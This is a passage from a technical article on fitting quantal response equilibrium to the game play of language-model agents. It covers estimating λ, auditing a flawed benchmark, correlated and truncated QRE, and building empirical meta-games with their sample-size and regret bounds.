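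The same sample shows why a positive temperature did not produce mixing. In all 16 Gemma 4 replies and all 12 Qwen3.8 replies, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly, then argued for a single action. In a separate task without an opponent, Foster told the models which probabilities to use. When these were unequal, Gemma 4, answering immediately, chose the more likely option in all 23,040 replies, at every temperature from 0.25 to 1.5.

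A random-number tool largely solved that problem by bringing all six models close to the probabilities they were supposed to use. In the game, Claude Haiku 5.5 played near equilibrium with the tool because it called the tool in almost every decision and based its choice on the result. The noise in such an agent's play comes mainly from the tool, and T matters mainly by affecting whether the model calls the tool and how it uses the number. Gemma 4 called the tool in only 7% of decisions at k = 4 and k = 8, and kept playing Top at least 96% of the time.

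## Estimating precision from observed play and testing the fit

An agent's sampling temperature does not determine its λ, because its logits may not follow the payoffs of the game. An evaluator therefore has to estimate λ from the moves that the agent made. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record every choice, the options available and whether the reply was valid.
2. Calculate each option's expected payoff against the opponents that the agent actually faced.
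3. Find the λ that makes the recorded choices most likely.
4. Resample whole games to obtain an interval for λ.
5. On games left out of the estimation, compare the fitted formula with Nash equilibrium, uniform play and a constant propensity.

Step 3 produces a number even if the agent ignored the payoffs or never answered at all, so the number means little without the other steps.

### Recording choices and replies

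For each decision, the record should contain the position, the options in the order shown to the agent, the raw reply and the move the software extracted from it. Some replies contain no legal move, and the evaluator needs a rule for them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), an experiment on risky choices by language models, kept such replies, marked them invalid and calculated choice rates from the rest. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) retried them up to three times. Neither rule biases the estimate of λ if replies fail at random. But if a model runs out of tokens mostly when it is undecided, both rules discard the replies most likely to contain a mistake, and the estimate comes out too high.

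Repeating the same decision is also useful, because only repeats can distinguish a model that chooses at random in every scenario from one that, like Gemma 4 in Foster's game, almost always makes the same choice within a scenario but chooses differently across scenarios. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, three open-weight models faced 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once each. The repeats helped to estimate both precision and a lapse rate, the share of choices made without regard to payoff. Leaving lapses out can badly distort λ. At λ = 5, a mistake that lowers the payoff by 2 should happen about once in 22,000 choices, so a few lapses where one option is much better pull the estimate down sharply.

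### Maximum likelihood

In a short game, the evaluator can calculate expected payoffs from how often the opponents made each of their moves. In a long game, the evaluator can estimate them by playing a position out many times with the same agents and averaging the results. Once these payoffs are known, Haile and colleagues point out, each player faces an ordinary single-agent choice problem. The evaluator then estimates a separate λ for each agent. If a single λ fits all the agents, and they played each other, they are in a logit QRE. The evaluator could instead solve for the equilibrium at each candidate λ and keep the λ whose equilibrium is closest to the data, but this assumes the agents are in equilibrium, which the evaluator may want to test.

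Let U_t(b) be the expected payoff of option b at decision t, and a_t the option that the agent chose. The logarithm of the probability of all the choices is

ln L(λ) = Σ_t [λ U_t(a_t) − ln Σ_b exp(λ U_t(b))].

Its slope with respect to λ is

Σ_t [U_t(a_t) − Σ_b p_t(b) U_t(b)],

where p_t(b) is the softmax probability. The slope is zero when the chosen actions have the same average payoff as the formula predicts, so maximum likelihood amounts to matching one average. The slope falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the sum over decisions of the variance of U_t under the softmax probabilities. The likelihood therefore has only one peak, and the standard error of λ is 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

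Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between two actions whose expected payoffs differ by 0.2, and it takes the better one 730 times. The log odds are ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.995, and dividing by 0.2 gives λ = 4.97. The variance at each decision is 0.2² × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.00788, which adds up to 7.88 over 1,000 decisions. The standard error of λ is therefore 1/√7.88 = 0.36, and its 95% interval runs from about 4.3 to 5.7.

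If the agent took the better action all 1,000 times, the likelihood would keep rising with λ and the estimate would be infinite, as Huang and colleagues found at T = 0. A lower limit is more informative in this case, since an agent with λ below 29 would have less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 choices. If the agent took the better action less than half the time, the best-fitting λ would be negative, and software that rules out negative values would return zero.

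The standard error of 0.36 treats the choices as independent and the payoffs as known. Choices within one game share an opponent and a history, so they may be far from independent. In the worst case, each of the 50 games contains 20 copies of a single choice, and the standard error is about 1.6. The bootstrap deals with this by drawing whole games at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. The evaluator recalculates the payoffs and λ for each sample, repeats this a couple of thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates.

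A simulation with known values of λ can show whether there are enough data to estimate it well. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran one for their bluffing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found almost no bias with 18 games or more. High values were harder to estimate, because an agent that nearly always picks the best action makes few of the mistakes that reveal its precision. A bluffing game played at λ = 2.5 carried only 19% as much information as one played at λ = 1, which makes the standard error about 2.3 times as large.

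### Payoff units

If the evaluator multiplies every payoff in the worked example by ten, the gap becomes 2 and the estimate of λ falls from 4.97 to 0.497, even though the agent's play hasn't changed. Raw values of λ therefore can't be compared across games with different payoff scales, and a ranking of agents by λ would partly reflect which games they played.

In *Beyond Equilibrium*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2010) raise this dependence on payoff units as an objection to QRE itself, since utilities have no natural scale. Their data on human players came from six studies, in which a point of payoff was worth between one cent and 40 cents. One remedy is to report τ in units of payoff, which gives 0.2 in the example before the rescaling and 2 after it. Another is to multiply λ by a typical payoff difference, which cancels the units. Pechon-Elkins and Chun multiply by the average range of payoffs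 at each decision, which turns a λ of 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini into 3.80.

Games can also share a payoff scale from the start. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four open-weight models play all 144 two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. They fitted one λ per model across all the games. In three of the models, choices depended on the payoff difference about twice as strongly as people's choices did. These values aren't QRE precisions because the expected payoffs were calculated as if the opponent chose each action with equal probability. Ranks also omit the size of payoff differences, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 3 to 4.

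### Simpler predictions

A λ well above zero shows that the agent favours better actions, but not that its choice probabilities depend on the size of the payoff difference, which is the distinctive prediction of the logit formula. The 730 choices in the example cannot show this dependence, because a constant probability of 73% fits them exactly as well as λ = 4.97.

Choices at a second payoff gap can distinguish the logit formula from a constant 73% rate. With λ = 4.97, the agent should take the better action 56% of the time when the gap is 0.05 and 92% of the time when it is 0.5. Suppose that it makes another 1,000 choices at a gap of 0.05 and again takes the better action 730 times. The best single λ for all 2,000 choices is about 6.0, which predicts 77% at the original gap of 0.2 and 57% at 0.05. The average log-likelihood per choice, where values closer to zero are better, is −0.611 for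 this fit, −0.693 for uniform play and −0.583 for the constant 73%. The logit formula therefore fits better than uniform play but worse than the constant rate, which an evaluator who compared it only with uniform play would miss.

Models should be scored on games that were not used to estimate them, since a model with more parameters nearly always fits its own estimation data better. Nash equilibrium has to be modified before it can be compared this way, because a single observed action to which it gives probability zero makes the probability of the whole dataset zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that in 62 of their 75 games, every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero to some action that people had chosen. They therefore added a fitted probability of a random action and, where a game had several equilibria, averaged the equilibria's predictions.

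They compared these predictions with QRE and with theories of limited reasoning. In the simplest, level-k, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and so on. QRE predicted held-out choices significantly better than two such theories in most datasets, but worse in three, including the one that combined all six studies. Quantal level-k, which combines softmax responses with limited reasoning, predicted best overall. People in one-off games seem to make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff, as QRE assumes, but they don't seem to have the accurate beliefs about each other that QRE also assumes.

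### Whether any behaviour could refute QRE

A good fit is evidence for QRE only if QRE could have failed to fit. Haile and colleagues proved that when the distribution of the private shocks to payoffs is unrestricted, QRE can fit any set of frequencies in any game, provided every action sometimes occurs. The logit formula assumes that these shocks are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution. The theorem holds even if the shocks must average zero and be either independent or identically distributed, as long as they need not be both.

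Suppose one of two actions is worth 0.2 less than the other, but a player chooses it 90% of the time. If the worse action receives a shock of +0.3 with probability 0.9 and −2.7 with probability 0.1, and the better action receives no shock, then the average shock is zero and the worse action comes out ahead 90% of the time.

In the other half of the theorem, both shocks must have the same distribution. Suppose the better action's shock is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, and the worse action's shock is that number plus 0.3, minus 3 if the total exceeds 1.5. Both shocks are then spread evenly over the same range, and the worse action is again ahead 90% of the time. Since a player's expected payoffs depend only on how often the others choose each action, an analyst can construct such shocks for every player at once.

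More rounds of the same game don't help because, by the theorem, QRE can match any frequencies they produce without restrictions on the noise. Haile and colleagues concluded that every test of QRE also tests some extra assumption about the noise, and that the assumption should be stated. They did not present the result as a refutation of QRE.

One such assumption is that the shocks are independent and identically distributed. By symmetry, each of two actions is then equally likely to get the larger shock, so the player must choose the better one more than half the time. This rules out the 90% in the example. Goeree and colleagues proposed regular QRE in response to an early draft of the theorem, and it directly requires players to choose better actions more often than worse ones.

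The logit formula is stricter still, but how much it rules out depends on the game. In a symmetric game with two actions, one λ is fitted to only one frequency. Haile and colleagues also discuss a game with three actions per player, from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper. Unless λ is very low, logit QRE predicts that each player almost never uses one of the three. Depending on λ, the remaining probability can be split between the other two in nearly any way that favours the Nash action. Haile and colleagues advise calculating the whole range of predictions before fitting any.

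The alternative is to hold the noise fixed across games. With a single λ for all games, an evaluator can use data from one game to predict play in the next. Fixed noise also has testable consequences that don't depend on the softmax formula. Suppose two games have the same actions but different payoffs, and that from the first to the second the expected payoff of A rises by 0.3, that of B rises by 0.1 and that of C falls by 0.2. Then the probability of A can't fall, and neither can the combined probability of A and B. Similarly, removing an action can't make any remaining action less likely if the expected payoffs of the remaining actions stay the same.

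That last condition is hard to meet with human opponents, who adjust when a player loses an option. If the opponent is a program, an evaluator can easily keep it unchanged while shortening the agent's list of moves.

The evidence that a fixed noise distribution can explain human play is mixed. Haile and colleagues cite an experiment on the traveler's dilemma, a game about compensation claims, where a single distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs, and a study of auctions that formally rejected a fixed distribution. Most of the studies they survey estimate a new λ for each version of a game, which improves the fit but doesn't test whether the noise stays fixed across versions.

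### An audit of 1,855 games

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's 2026 audit details how such estimates go wrong. They were correcting the first release of their own benchmark, in which seven language models had played 1,855 games of five kinds, including a bluffing game, a 15-round prisoner's dilemma and a sealed-bid auction.

The worst fault was a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned the empty answers that the software silently replaced. In the bluffing game, the software substituted a claim of 1, which is never a bluff. It did this for 86% of GPT-5-mini's moves and nearly all of Kimi K2's. In the prisoner's dilemma, it substituted defection, which it did for 78% of Kimi K2's moves. In the auction, it substituted the equilibrium bid, so a model that had failed to answer appeared to bid perfectly.

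The first release gave Kimi K2 a λ of 1.10 in the prisoner's dilemma and credited it with well-timed defections, but both results came from the substitution rule rather than the model's own play. The bluffing-game ratings of models that had answered properly were also inflated, by 43 to 176 points, because those models had beaten opponents that weren't choosing their own moves. The corrected analysis counts a move only if it matches the raw reply.

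The first release also used the wrong equilibrium. It reported that bluffing had converged to within 4% of an equilibrium rate of 0.340, but that rate came from payoffs the software never used. In the game as played, the higher claim earns 3 and a tie earns 1. A player who catches a bluff earns 4 and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who makes a false accusation loses 2 and the accused earns 2.

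Solving this game exactly gives an equilibrium in which a player holding a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player holding a 2 claims 3 or 4, and a player holding any other number claims it honestly. A third of all claims of 6 are bluffs, so a challenge earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average and challengers are indifferent, as a mixed equilibrium requires. Players bluff on every 1 and 2 and never on a 3, so the bluff rate is 2/3 on numbers up to 3 and 1/3 over all six numbers. The old target of 0.340 referred to numbers up to 3, and its closeness to the overall rate is a coincidence.

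The apparent convergence came largely from the empty replies. The recorded bluff rate on low numbers fell to 0.344 in the last two rounds, but among valid replies it was 0.52, down from a peak of 0.64 in rounds 3 and 4.

The table below gives the corrected results for the five models with usable data in the bluffing game. The last three columns show the average log-likelihood per choice on held-out games, where the choice is whether to bluff on a number up to 3. Assigning each option a probability of one half would give −0.693.

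| Model | Bluff rate | λ, all claims (95% interval) | Fitted constant | Constant 2/3 | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.109 | 1.11 (0.93–1.31) | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.291 | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.693 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.630 | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.691 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.711 | 0.77 (0.70–0.86) | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.680 |
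| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.732 | 0.53 (0.47–0.58) | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.693 |

A constant bluff rate, fitted to each model separately, predicted bluffing better than QRE for all five models. QRE predicted hardly better than a coin toss because the λ fitted to this decision was about zero, even though the λ fitted to the full range of claims is clearly positive. The equilibrium's rate of 2/3 for numbers up to 3 predicted as well as the fitted constant for DeepSeek V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose own rates happen to be close to 2/3. The equilibrium's prediction of which numbers to bluff on failed for every model.

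QRE's poor result is less conclusive than it looks in the table. The expected payoffs used for the QRE column were calculated from the discarded payoff rules and an assumed chance of being challenged, which started at 40% and changed by a fixed formula. Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose both and treat λ only as a summary of the data. A fit that used the real payoffs and the opponents' actual challenges might have done better.

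But no such fit could succeed for Claude Haiku 4.5, which bluffed on 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s. Under the real payoffs, a bluff of 5 is worth the same whatever number the player holds. An honest claim is worth at least as much on a 3 as on a 1, because a higher claim wins more comparisons and attracts more false accusations, each of which earns 2. A player with a 3 also has fewer higher numbers to claim. Logit response therefore predicts less bluffing on a 3 than on a 1, at any λ and against any opponents, but Claude bluffed more on a 3.

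In the prisoner's dilemma, every model with usable data had an estimated λ of zero, with an upper limit of at most 0.002. Zero should mean uniform play, yet these models cooperated in 85% to 99.5% of rounds. The payoff index used in the fit mostly favours defection, so the models were consistently choosing the lower-rated action, and the estimates stayed at zero because the estimator could not go below it.

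The first release had also compared theories on different sets of choices for different models. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun scored every theory on the same choices, the best-fitting theory changed for four of the seven models.

### Truncated QRE

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tried to separate the depth of a model's reasoning from the noise in its choices. They tested 22 language models from 2024 and early 2025, at T = 1, on 13 games, including competitive, coordination and hidden-information games.

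Their tool, truncated QRE, is close to quantal level-k. Each choice comes from a player at some level k, and the levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean m, so level k has probability m^k e^(−m)/k!. A level-k player responds by softmax to the play of the levels below it, with precision λ_k = γk. Level 0 therefore chooses uniformly, and higher levels reason more deeply and choose more precisely. The factor γ is meant to account for the game's difficulty, so that m measures reasoning. Unlike in a QRE, players do not have correct beliefs about each other, because each level expects to face only lower ones.

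GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest reasoning levels in most games, though smaller models sometimes matched them. Asking models to reason step by step raised the estimated level of some weaker models but did little for stronger ones or harmed them.

These levels should be treated with caution because Jia and colleagues fitted m and γ separately for each game, so the estimates were not tested across games. A symmetric game with two actions also provides only one frequency for fitting the two parameters. Suppose that one action is always worth 1 more than the other and a model chooses it 73% of the time. A mean level of 1 with γ = 1.38 gives that frequency, and so does a mean level of 2 with γ = 0.57. The data cannot distinguish these two fits, although one implies twice the depth of the other. Games with more actions, or with different payoffs for the two players, provide more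 frequencies to fit.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun add that differences in the best-fitting parameters may reflect only different habits or software faults without a constant propensity for comparison and a check on replies.

### Correlated QRE

Logit QRE assumes that players randomise independently. Correlated equilibrium drops that assumption. A mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player their part, and no player can gain by disobeying. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) allows for imperfect play, as QRE does, by permitting a limited gain from disobeying each recommendation. Among the joint distributions that respect these limits, it selects the one with the highest entropy. The limits, called slacks, replace λ as the quantities to estimate. For any fixed set of slacks the prediction exists and is unique, whereas logit QRE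 can have several equilibria at a fixed λ.

They tested it on twelve two-player, two-action games that already had data on human play, and collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six OpenAI models. The paper introduces these models as GPT-5.x deployments, but its appendix lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, each with a mini version. They also tested games with more actions or a third player. They measured fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood per observation that a prediction loses compared with the observed frequencies, so lower values mean a better fit.

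| Data | Cases | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People against people | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI against AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| People against AI (constructed) | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Three AI players | 56 | 0.495 | 0.632 |

Correlated QRE fitted better than logit QRE on average for people, for pairs of AI models and for all 56 combinations of three models. Logit QRE fitted better for people against AI, but the people and models didn't play each other. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the people's frequencies by the models', which made the two sides independent and left no correlation for correlated QRE to capture.

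The advantage for pairs of AI models comes from one of the twelve games. Without that game, the average favours logit QRE, which fitted better in seven of the twelve. The advantage is unlikely to come from coordination, because each model answered in a separate call with no history or shared signal.

In seven games with three to seven actions per player, correlated QRE won 111 of 147 comparisons and lost 24, and 12 were undecided. Sixteen of the losses came from a single game. Correlated QRE also tended to do badly when two GPT-5 models played each other, because their choices were highly concentrated and the entropy rule favours spread-out predictions.

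In two of these seven games, however, the reported divergences for logit QRE can't be the lowest possible. They average 10.6 in a game with 9 combinations of actions and 7.4 in one with 25. Setting λ to zero predicts uniform play, whose divergence can't exceed ln(9) = 2.2 in the first game or ln(25) = 3.2 in the second, so the fitting procedure must have missed better values of λ. These two games account for 36 of correlated QRE's 111 wins and almost all of its average advantage across the seven. In the other five, it still won 75 comparisons and lost 18.

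None of these comparisons adjusts for the extra parameters in correlated QRE. It has a slack for every action of every player, which makes four in a two-player, two-action game, compared with a single λ. The joint frequencies in such a game are four numbers that add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. Zhao and colleagues state that their results measure fit to the data used for estimation. They do not penalize the additional parameters or hold out any games for testing.

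A restricted version for the human data, with one slack shared by all players and actions, can be compared with logit QRE on equal terms. Its average divergence is 0.0072, still below the 0.0093 of logit QRE. It fits better in six games, worse in five and equally well in one.

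## Building the meta-game and choosing a solution concept

A fitted λ describes how closely an agent's moves follow the payoffs, but it doesn't tell an evaluator which agent to use. To choose one, the evaluator can build a meta-game from matches between whole agents. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method to studies of bidding and pricing programs around 2000. Researchers have since applied it to auctions, poker, Go and StarCraft.

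The evaluator fixes the set of agents, decides which seats they can fill and what counts as a payoff, plays the matches, and enters the average results in a table with an error estimate for each. Most of these steps involve a choice that can change which agent ranks first.

### Agents, seats and payoffs

A model sampled at two temperatures needs two entries in the table. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), neural networks played Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, at T = 0.1, and low temperatures made them easier to exploit. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) ran all ten of its language models at T = 1, so its results can't show whether any would do better at another temperature.

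An agent that learns during a match can be treated as one fixed choice in the meta-game, made up of a starting policy and the rule for updating it. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) did this in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* for programs that set prices in a repeated market. Training gives a different starting policy each time, so they sorted the policies into types and built many tables, each using one randomly drawn policy from each type. When both sellers had the same costs, every kind of algorithm they tried had at least one equilibrium with prices above the competitive level. Shorter matches reduced this collusion among Q-learning agents.

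The seats may also differ, as with a buyer and a seller, who need separate payoff tables. The countries in Diplomacy differ in strength, but an evaluator can assign them at random, which gives every seat the same expected payoffs. The meta-game is then symmetric, so an agent's payoff depends on which agents fill the other seats but not on who sits where. But the table no longer shows whether an agent plays one country well and another badly.

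The choice of payoff can reverse a ranking. In Mammadli and colleagues' Cournot duopoly game, where two firms each decide how much to produce, Llama 3.3 70B earned the highest average profit, 48.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. When low running costs counted as much as profit, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B came first, with 69.8 against 65.7.

Finally, the meta-game can have equilibria that the base game lacks. Take ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators earn 3 each per round, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. The only equilibrium outcome of this base game is constant defection. Now let the players choose between an agent that always defects and one that plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 each, and a player that switches to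 the defector earns only 14, so it is an equilibrium for both players to choose tit-for-tat. This equilibrium disappears if the evaluator adds an agent that plays tit-for-tat until the last round and then defects, because that agent earns 32 against tit-for-tat. *CoopEval* (2026), which presents meta-games of language models in social dilemmas, colours each cell to show how the models' results compare with the Nash and cooperative payoffs of the base game.

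### How many games the table needs

Seven seats can be filled from 21 agents in 21^7, or about 1.8 billion, ways, each of which is a profile. In a symmetric meta-game only the number of copies of each agent matters, which reduces the count to 888,030, the number of ways to pick seven agents from 21 with repetition. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021) studied a Diplomacy meta-game of this size. Entering each of its agents at a second temperature would make 42 agents and 73.6 million profiles.

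Every profile needs many games because a single game gives little more than a win or a loss. The estimate of a win rate p from n independent games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With seven equal agents, p is 1/7, so p(1 − p) is 0.122. Estimating p to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 4,700 games under the normal approximation (1.96² × 0.122/0.01²). It takes about 24,500 under Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution (0.122/(0.05 × 0.01²)). Even at 4,700 games per profile, the whole table would take 4.2 billion games.

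Gemp and colleagues give much lower figures of 223 games for an error of 0.01 and about 150 for an error of 0.015. These are the square roots of the correct Chebyshev counts, which are 50,000 and 22,222 if nothing is known about the win rate. Their estimate of over 100 million games for the full table is therefore too low by a factor of about 150. They didn't fill the table because their solver samples payoffs only as needed.

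A two-player design requires fewer games. One player chooses an agent for a single seat, and the other chooses one agent for the remaining six. With 21 agents, this takes 441 matchups and about two million games at the same accuracy. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* includes such tables alongside the seven-player game. They show how an agent does when the other six seats all use the same agent, but not when those seats use different agents.

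### From payoff errors to regret

Suppose that every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, prove that an exact Nash equilibrium of the table is then a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game, which means that no player's regret exceeds 2ε. Let û stand for the payoffs in the table, u for the true ones, and x for the equilibrium. Averaging over the other players' choices can't make an error larger than ε, so for any agent a that player i might switch to,

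u_i(a, x_-i) ≤ û_i(a, x_-i) + ε ≤ û_i(x) + ε ≤ u_i(x) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because nobody gains by deviating from x in the table. The factor of 2 arises because the table may contain both an underestimate of the alternative's payoff and an overestimate of the equilibrium's. If x is instead a QRE of the table, the regret in the table is at most ln(m)/λ for m agents, and the true regret is at most ln(m)/λ + 2ε. For 21 agents, λ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The true game here contains only the agents in the table, so the lemma does not bound the gain from switching to a new agent.

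The lemma also requires every estimated payoff to be within ε of its true value at the same time. With a separate 95% interval for each of 888,030 profiles, about 44,000 intervals would miss the true value on average. The full table has 4.8 million win rates, one for each agent in each profile. Using Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to payoffs between 0 and 1, guaranteeing that all of them are within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 95,000 games per profile.

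Small tables can be just as short of data. Tuyls and colleagues analysed three versions of the Go program AlphaGo that had played each other 63, 65 and 133 times. For ε = 0.15 they could guarantee only 78% confidence, and the resulting bound on regret is 0.30, on a scale where an even match is worth 0.5. The lemma describes the worst case, though, and the table often gives a tighter bound. In the equilibrium of the AlphaGo table, both players choose the version without a value network. The version without rollouts (random playouts to the end of the game) won 39% of its games against it. Even if the true rate is 0.15 higher, the version without rollouts wins 54%, so a player who switched to it would gain at most 0.04.

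### The noise in tables of language models

Mammadli and colleagues played each pair of their ten models 300 times in each of five games. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops between battlefields, average scores ranged only from 48.5 to 50.6 out of 100, because nearly all the models spread their troops evenly. In Cournot duopoly, average scores ranged from 7.8 to 48.9. To see how many runs such a comparison needs, the researchers drew random subsets of the runs and checked how many pairs of models kept the same order as in the full data. Reaching 95% agreement took 20 runs in Cournot duopoly and 200 in Colonel Blotto. These counts are optimistic, since a subset of 200 runs contains two thirds of the data it is compared with.

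They also calculated the smallest difference between two models that their design could detect. The share of differences large enough to detect stopped rising after about 150 runs. It stopped because the formula treats the opponents as a sample from a larger population, so more runs against the same few opponents eventually stop helping. But in a meta-game, the opponents are the options the players have, and the table should record the variation between them. The error in a single cell keeps shrinking as the number of runs grows.

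Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, had far fewer games per cell. They used 80,100 games of bargaining, trading and persuasion between 13 language models, under 28 sets of market rules. A regulator chooses the rules that give the fairest or most efficient equilibrium, and releasing a new model can change that choice. They found that a release often helps one player and harms the other. In up to about three in ten of these cases, neither player uses the new model, because the regulator has switched to rules under which it isn't worth using.

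The 80,100 games are spread over all the ordered pairs of models and all the sets of rules, which leaves about 17 per cell. If payoffs within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the cell's mean is about 0.07. That is larger than either change in the study's leading example, where the release raises one player's payoff from 0.49 to 0.52 and lowers the other's from 0.50 to 0.46. Shapira and colleagues report confidence intervals narrower than two percentage points for their main percentages, but these reflect the 53,079 releases they compared in each setting, all of which reuse the same cells. Bootstrapping the games within each cell and solving the table again for every sample would be more informative.

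### A table with two winners

Suppose that agent B beats agent A in 60% of their games, A beats C in 95%, and B beats C in 55%. The table gives the win rate of the agent in the row:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.617 |
| **B** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.550 |
| **C** | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.333 |

A has the best average because of its results against C. But a player should not expect an opponent to choose C, because B does better than C against every agent. With C ruled out, B does better than A against both remaining agents, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose B. Without C in the evaluation, B would also have had the better average, by 0.55 to 0.45.

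Diplomacy agents show a similar pattern. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, an agent trained with FPPI-1 scored 26.4% against six agents that imitate human players, while one trained with FPPI-2 scored 19.4%. Against six FPPI-2 agents, the FPPI-1 agent scored 4.5% and a seventh FPPI-2 agent scored 12.7%. The better choice between the two therefore depends on which opponents a player expects.

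The three-agent table also shows why low regret doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Suppose B and C played 100 games and C won 52 of them, although its true win rate is 45%. An error of this size, 1.4 standard errors, is not unusual. The agents would then form a cycle, and the table's equilibrium would be 79% B, 17.5% C and 3.5% A. In the true game, this mixture has a regret of only 0.012, far below the lemma's bound of 0.14, but its probability for B is 21 percentage points too low.

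An evaluator can read such a table in at least five ways:

| Solution concept | Assumption about the players | Unique? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Opponents choose evenly among all agents | Yes | One average per agent |
| Nash equilibrium | Each player best-responds to the others | Not in general | Low in two-player zero-sum games, otherwise high in the worst case |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | A shared random draw assigns the agents, and no player gains by opting out in advance | Rarely | Polynomial in the number of profiles |
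| α-Rank | Populations copy successful agents and occasionally try others | Yes, for a given α | Polynomial in the number of profiles |
| QRE | Each player responds to the others by softmax | At high τ, and at every τ in two-player zero-sum games | Low at high τ; at low τ, as high as for Nash equilibrium in the worst case |

The average score requires far fewer games than the alternatives. Each game gives seven results, so 21 agents need only about 14,000 games for averages accurate to 0.01. It is the right measure if future opponents will resemble a uniform draw from the pool. Uniform choice is also the QRE at λ = 0, so the average score and the Nash equilibrium correspond to opposite ends of the QRE path.

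### Why two-player zero-sum games are easy

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Win rates fit this description because the two players' rates add up to 1, so subtracting a half from each makes them sum to zero. A player can find the mixture of agents with the best guaranteed win rate by maximising v, subject to the mixture having a win rate of at least v against every opposing agent. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Gemp and colleagues mention a two-player StarCraft meta-game with 888 agents that takes several seconds to solve.

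Such a game may have more than one equilibrium, but it doesn't matter which one a player uses. Let u be the first player's payoff, which the second player wants to make small, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Since each strategy is a best response to its partner,

u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Therefore x is also a best response to y′, and y′ to x, so the players can pick their equilibrium strategies separately and still end up in equilibrium.

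Other games lack this property. Suppose two agents follow different conventions, like driving on the left or the right, so that two copies of the same agent get 1 each and a mismatched pair gets nothing. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose the first agent, for both to choose the second, or for each to choose between them with equal probability. If one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both get nothing. When a game had several equilibria, Shapira and colleagues averaged the payoffs over all those their solver returned. In the conventions game, the three equilibria have payoffs of 1, 1 and 0.5, and the average of 0.83 is not the payoff of any of them.

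An equilibrium in which the players choose different agents is also awkward for ranking. In the game of chicken, where each player either dares or swerves, each does best by doing the opposite of the other. In Mammadli and colleagues' experiment, Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3B version never did. If one player chooses the 8B model and the other chooses the 3B, neither has much reason to switch, but this doesn't rank either agent above the other. Gemp and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy. Every symmetric game has at least one such equilibrium.

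The payoffs in Diplomacy also add up to a constant, but this doesn't make a game with three or more players easier to solve. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices to make and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. Solving three-player zero-sum games is therefore at least as hard as solving two-player games in general.

### How hard Nash equilibrium is

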